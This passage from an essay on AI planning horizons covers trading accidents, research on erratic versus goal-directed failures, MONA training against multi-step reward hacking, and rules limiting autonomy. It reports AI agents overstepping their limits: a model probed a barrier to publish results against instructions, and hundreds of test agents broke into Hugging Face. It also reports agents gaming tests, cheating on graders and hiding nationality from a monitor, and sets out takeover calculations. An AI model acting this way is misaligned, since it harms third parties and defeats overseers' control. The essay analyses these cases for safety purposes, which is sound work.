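It is less clear how much of this was due to speed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that market conditions were already getting worse. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three days before. Fast trading therefore wasn't enough to cause a crash. It probably explains why prices fell within minutes rather than hours, but we can't tell whether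 prices would still have fallen if traders had been slower.

Speed is easier to isolate in the case of Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers. On 1 August 2012, that server ran an old function that sent orders but no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough. It made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

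That is about 1,500 trades and $170,000 per second. A clerk making one trade every ten seconds would have needed 15 months without a break to make as many trades, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed the error in that time. The function had no skill and no aim beyond sending the next order, though it had direct access to the market. The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

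Knight's staff were too slow to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. At the average rate of loss, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have limited the damage to about $10 million.

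### Do longer tasks make failures more consistent?

Knight's server kept making the same mistake, but a language model may fail differently on each attempt at a task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tend to fail consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or erratically. This matters for the debate about long horizons because an AI that gathers power over many years has to keep pursuing the same goal.

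They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. Suppose three heaters are supposed to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees:

| Temperature on different nights | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
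| Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 or 22, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 20 or 24, equally often | 4 | 4 | 50% |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues replaced the squared distances with relative entropy. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question or task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

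When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic failures, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of confusion.

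On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test, small networks learned to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the minimum of a function. The larger networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, as they reduced bias much faster than variance.

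Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while bias and variance both fall. If a model's bias² falls from 3 to 0.25 and its variance from 1 to 0.75, its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 75%.

The measure also compares results rather than goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night has the same goal each time, though a record of the windows would look erratic. A hidden goal could likewise make a model fail in many different ways.

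The most serious limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the developers' objective in their tasks closely matched what people wanted. The researchers worry that where the two differ, the mismatch would come to cause most of the error as models improve. The program that designs bridges behaves this way, exploiting the gap in the tests more consistently as it searches more designs.

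### Asking models how they value delay

Error-incoherence doesn't show how far ahead a model's aims reach. One way to investigate this is to offer a model choices between money now and more money later. Mazeika and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted its choices.

A hyperbolic discounter can give the distant future far more weight than an exponential one. If the weight is 1/(1 + 0.1t), with t in months, a reward counts for 45% of its size after one year and 7.7% after ten. An exponential discounter who gives the one-year reward the same weight gives the ten-year reward only 0.04%, about 200 times less.

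These choices may be weak evidence of how a model acts. The model receives no money and doesn't have to wait. Its training text contains many human opinions about money and patience, so the model may be reproducing a human pattern that has no influence on its work as a coding agent. A better test would give an agent a shortcut that causes trouble later in the same project, then vary the delay. If the agent avoids the shortcut when the trouble comes after an hour but takes it when the trouble comes after a month, that would be some evidence about its horizon.

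### A model that keeps trying

A model can also become more dangerous by working longer towards a near-term goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When OpenAI's staff used it under monitoring, it did things that earlier tests had not revealed.

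In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on the public website GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier that blocked outside sites. It found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

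OpenAI blames persistence, but persistence and strength can substitute for each other. If each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1% chance of success, a model needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of getting through. A more skilled model with a 5% chance per attempt needs 59. We don't know whether the earlier models would have succeeded if made to continue for an hour. Testing this would help separate the effect of persistence from that of strength.

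OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs. This partly fits the results of Hägele and colleagues, since mistakes increased with the length of the run. But a model that loses a restriction and retains its task keeps pursuing the same goal with fewer limits, rather than simply becoming erratic.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks its whole sequence of actions. Checking each action separately had not been enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. So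 far, the evidence that the safeguards work comes only from OpenAI's own assessment.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI calls their actions a byproduct of trying to solve the test.

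METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task and unethical.

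ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks therefore looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the correct answer for any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the break-in.

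Passing a test that ends within days is a near-term aim. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The break-in is therefore good evidence that AI agents can do serious harm without a long-term goal, if they are strong enough and something useful to them is behind a barrier.

Some agents nevertheless acted to affect what happened after their own runs ended. They did experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. A few had little to lose because they already expected to fail, but METR also found a general inclination to help their "peers". In these cases, the agents' planning horizon extended beyond their own run, but not beyond the group's attempt to beat the test.

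Training may have encouraged this. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which could explain why they followed each other's requests. OpenAI also trained the main model while agents could already use an unintended message board and reach the internet.

About 95% of the agents involved ran what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol. This is at most weak evidence that persistence mattered more than strength, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If 95% of all the agents in the test ran the internal model, agents of both kinds were equally likely to take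 part.

Working together made the agents stronger. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. In particular, a lone agent can't sacrifice its run for an experiment and then use the result. The group never found a general way to fool the scoring program in the period METR studied, so it is hard to say how much cooperation helped with the agents' actual aim.

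Speed seems to have mattered less here than at Knight Capital. The agents worked quickly, and hundreds switched to the attack within a day, but OpenAI had warnings well before that. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI shut it down, made some changes and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It noticed the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

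METR's account of the motives relies on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators used Sol for most of the material because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR warns that Sol's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to repeat the test with shorter runs, solvable tasks or no contact between agents, and compare the results. METR had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and blocked its own researchers from using it.

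## Does shortening an AI system's horizon make it safer?

The Hugging Face agents differed from earlier ones in too many ways to isolate the effect of their horizon, but in a small experiment researchers can change only the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this to test a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA only addresses hacks that need two or more steps working together, so it can't stop an agent from flattering a user in a single reply.

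### The training rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the discounted return from that step on. MONA cuts off everything after the current step and adds an overseer's opinion:

MONA credit = reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must give the estimate without seeing the action's consequences. Developers split each recorded run into one-step episodes and train on them as usual.

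Suppose an agent can disable a sensor now, which earns nothing, and collect 10 extra points later because the sensor is off. Ordinary training credits the first step with nearly all of those points. Under MONA, the step gets credit only if the overseer approves of it. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the plan, as long as disabling the sensor looks less useful than continuing the task.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading the overseer.

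### Three tests

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the program itself. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed, so writing trivial tests made the reward easier to earn.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was exploiting this. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. This did slightly better than real sorting, because each character of code lowered the score by 0.002 points and the fake solution was eight characters shorter. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs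 did better on tests that the agents hadn't written.

It is less clear why MONA avoided trivial tests. David Lindner, one of its developers, thinks the grader slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions didn't ask for that (Filan, 2025). If the grader had scored tests only on correctness, a trivial test would have done about as well as a thorough one, and MONA would have pushed the agent neither way. The team never tried a grader without the suspected bias.

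In the second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses matched it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

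The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality did not change its score.

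In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still hid nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it before they trained it, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to hide it.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4-by-4 grid. An agent gets a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives these figures:

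| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The ideal approval was also unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended.

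Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on example runs to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. The agent then usually failed at its task of pushing a box into a hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It had also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this result about whether learned approval is safe.

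MONA also worked on an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA can remove such tricks as well as keep agents from discovering them.

### When approval brings the later reward back

In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the resulting score was used as approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it went back to conveying nationality through tone because this swayed the fixed model's decision. Approval that depends on outcomes can therefore undo the benefit of a short horizon.

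An overseer who imagines the outcome can make the same mistake. Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in 2020, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. For example, an AI might write the first paragraph of a book. The overseer pictures a finished book that sells well, doesn't notice that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph. An agent that maximizes approval at every step could then write the whole book.

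Lindner agreed that such a policy might score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because training changes an agent a little at a time and the first steps of a strange plan usually look bad. Filan replied with the example of an AI that happens to make a mildly intoxicating chemical. If the overseer expects to be pleased with the chemical and takes that as a good sign, each small change towards a stronger drug earns more approval. Lindner's only answer was that the later reward had leaked into the approval.

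The danger is greatest when an overseer foresees that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who also foresees how will reject the plan, and one who doesn't foresee success has no reason to approve it. Lindner expects this partial foresight to be rare in one person, but he accepts that it could arise in a prediction market, where some traders might spot a trick and bet on the agent's success without telling anyone why.

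How well a short horizon prevents multi-step hacks depends largely on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a hack takes five steps and the overseer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each one. The overseer will approve all five steps 0.03% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if a single misunderstanding causes all five. Ngo's book is an example of a single misunderstanding, so I find his objection stronger than Lindner's reply suggests.

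### Why a shorter horizon guarantees nothing

Farquhar and colleagues also consider horizons between a single step and the whole task. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally led to more cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A developer could use this to choose a safe horizon, but only if they knew how many steps the shortest hack takes.

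The relation between horizon and reward isn't always steady, either. The paper gives an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. These rewards would produce that result:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Path B | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only one step takes path A. An agent that counts two steps prefers path B, which scores 9 against −9 for path A, but one that counts all three prefers path A again. In the same way, a one-step agent can enter a long hack without planning it if the first move happens to give a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberately searching for hacks, but because of it they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out any class of hacks.

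The length of a step matters as well, because an agent that can write and run a large program in one step has much more opportunity to cheat. In the programming test, an agent could cheat entirely within the second step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code helped to prevent this.

### Can myopic training produce a far-sighted system?

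MONA removes a reward for long-range scheming, but not necessarily a goal the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong character of its own could pursue hacks its training never encouraged.

Approval might even help create long-term goals. Carlsmith argues that models are more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the episode when developers train them to pursue long-term aims, even if the training episodes are short. MONA is close to this, since the overseer rewards actions it expects to be useful later. An agent could therefore learn to care about the distant result itself, and this wouldn't show until it disagreed with the overseer about how to achieve it.

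Training discourages behaviour that gives up reward now for a gain later. But *Non-myopia stories* notes that this pressure doesn't apply outside training, when nothing modifies the model any more.

Mark Xu and Hubinger discuss a myopic agent that only imitates a person in *Open Problems in Myopia*. The agent would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. Nobody scores the consequences of its actions, so it also avoids Ngo's objection. Its safety still depends on how accurately it imitates, and even a perfect imitator cannot outperform the person.

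### What the short horizon costs

MONA can do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if approval equals the value that the expert could get from the next state. If approval instead equals the next state's value under the best possible policy, Bellman's equation implies that the agent is optimal.

Actual overseers will miss some good moves. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in training. Lindner still expects MONA to produce systems well above human level, because people can recognize a good research proposal that they would never have thought of. Filan suggested training a Go program using approval based on a strong amateur's level of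 judgement, then measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would help measure how much performance is lost by relying on an overseer's approval, at least for a game.

Approval also gives the overseer more work. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can use the reply to judge whether the email was good. A MONA overseer has to judge the email without waiting for the reply. Waiting would make the judgement more accurate, but it would also reward the agent for tricking the recipient into writing a pleasing reply.

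Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They gave this advice in 2025, when bad behaviour seemed easy enough to detect and correct. The advice has looked weaker since the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI received warnings and carried on.

Two older proposals restrict what the whole system does, instead of just changing its training signal. One, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, puts the agent in a sealed room. Its safety depends on what the agent believes about its reward. A model of the world in which events outside the room affect the reward could fit everything the agent has seen. The designers therefore favour models that need less memory, assuming that representing the outside world takes more.

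Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could provide advanced AI as many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Designing a drug, for example, takes great expertise but doesn't require a machine that is free to act for years. The risk is that somebody connects the services through a shared memory and so rebuilds a long-running agent.

### Could a regulator measure horizon or autonomy?

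Cohen and colleagues want to ban the most capable long-term planning agents, and would judge capability by the resources used in training. Osogami (2025) objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from computation it does while running.

The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to estimate, but a regulator can't tell from it whether training rewarded the model for results one step ahead or a thousand. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, so Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

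The discount factor wouldn't help inspectors measure a system's horizon, because nearly all developers of language models set it to 1. A better measure might be the longest delay between an action and a reward that can reinforce it, which inspectors could read from the training code and logs. This delay would be a single step for MONA and up to a whole episode for ordinary training. Inspectors would also have to check how developers select among finished models, since Krueger and colleagues' myopic agents learned to cooperate through selection. Even then, they would have measured only the horizon of the training, which could differ from the horizon of the system's goals.

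Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row on its own. The simplest form of his rule lets an agent take T consecutive actions if every sequence of T − 1 actions is known to carry very low risk. He assumes that designers can exclude actions that are harmful by themselves, so the danger comes from long combinations. An agent can record its own actions, but nobody can observe the full state of the world. Such a rule could have covered the Hugging Face agents, whose runs were long although their goal was short-term.

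The number of actions can be a misleading guide to how long an agent runs, though. An agent that issues a command every second uses up 100 actions in less than two minutes. If each action starts an overnight computation, the same 100 actions last more than three months. Osogami rejects limits on working computation partly because one run can store its results for another. Action limits have a similar weakness, because an agent that stops after 100 actions can leave notes that let a successor continue its work.

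It is also hard to know that a sequence carries very low risk. After 3,000 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. That is far too high for the catastrophes this rule is meant to prevent.

An annex to the EU's AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, but the Act sets no threshold for planning horizon or length of autonomous operation. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed "long-range autonomy" as a research category, without a capability threshold that would trigger safeguards.

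### Slowing agents down

Limiting a system's speed doesn't require knowing its goals. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% during the day, whatever the cause. In the flash crash, a five-second halt was enough for prices to begin recovering. Markets have a price that everyone can watch, but for an AI agent, somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are serious enough to trigger a delay, such as changing access rights or copying itself to another machine.

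A compulsory wait makes a takeover less attractive to an impatient agent. In the earlier calculation, where cooperating earns 80% of the maximum reward and an attempt to seize control has a 95% chance of success, a one-step attempt is worthwhile for any horizon above 6.3 steps. Adding a ten-step wait raises that threshold to about 70 steps, but an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps would still try.

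For such a patient agent, the delay matters only if people use it to intervene. If their response lowers the chance of success from 95% to 75%, the attempt becomes worse than cooperation at every horizon, because cooperation already brings 80%. The data centre's operators, who need half an hour to react, could stop a 12-minute takeover if every change of control had to wait an hour.

Pausing before a few important actions need not delay a project much. An hour's pause before each of the roughly 50 workflows in the Bun translation would have added about two days to the project's 11 days. Pausing before every command would have made it far too slow, but pausing only before important commands can miss a series of steps that each look harmless. People also have to use the time they gain. For example, OpenAI let its test keep running for the two weeks between the first alert and the Hugging Face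 break-in.
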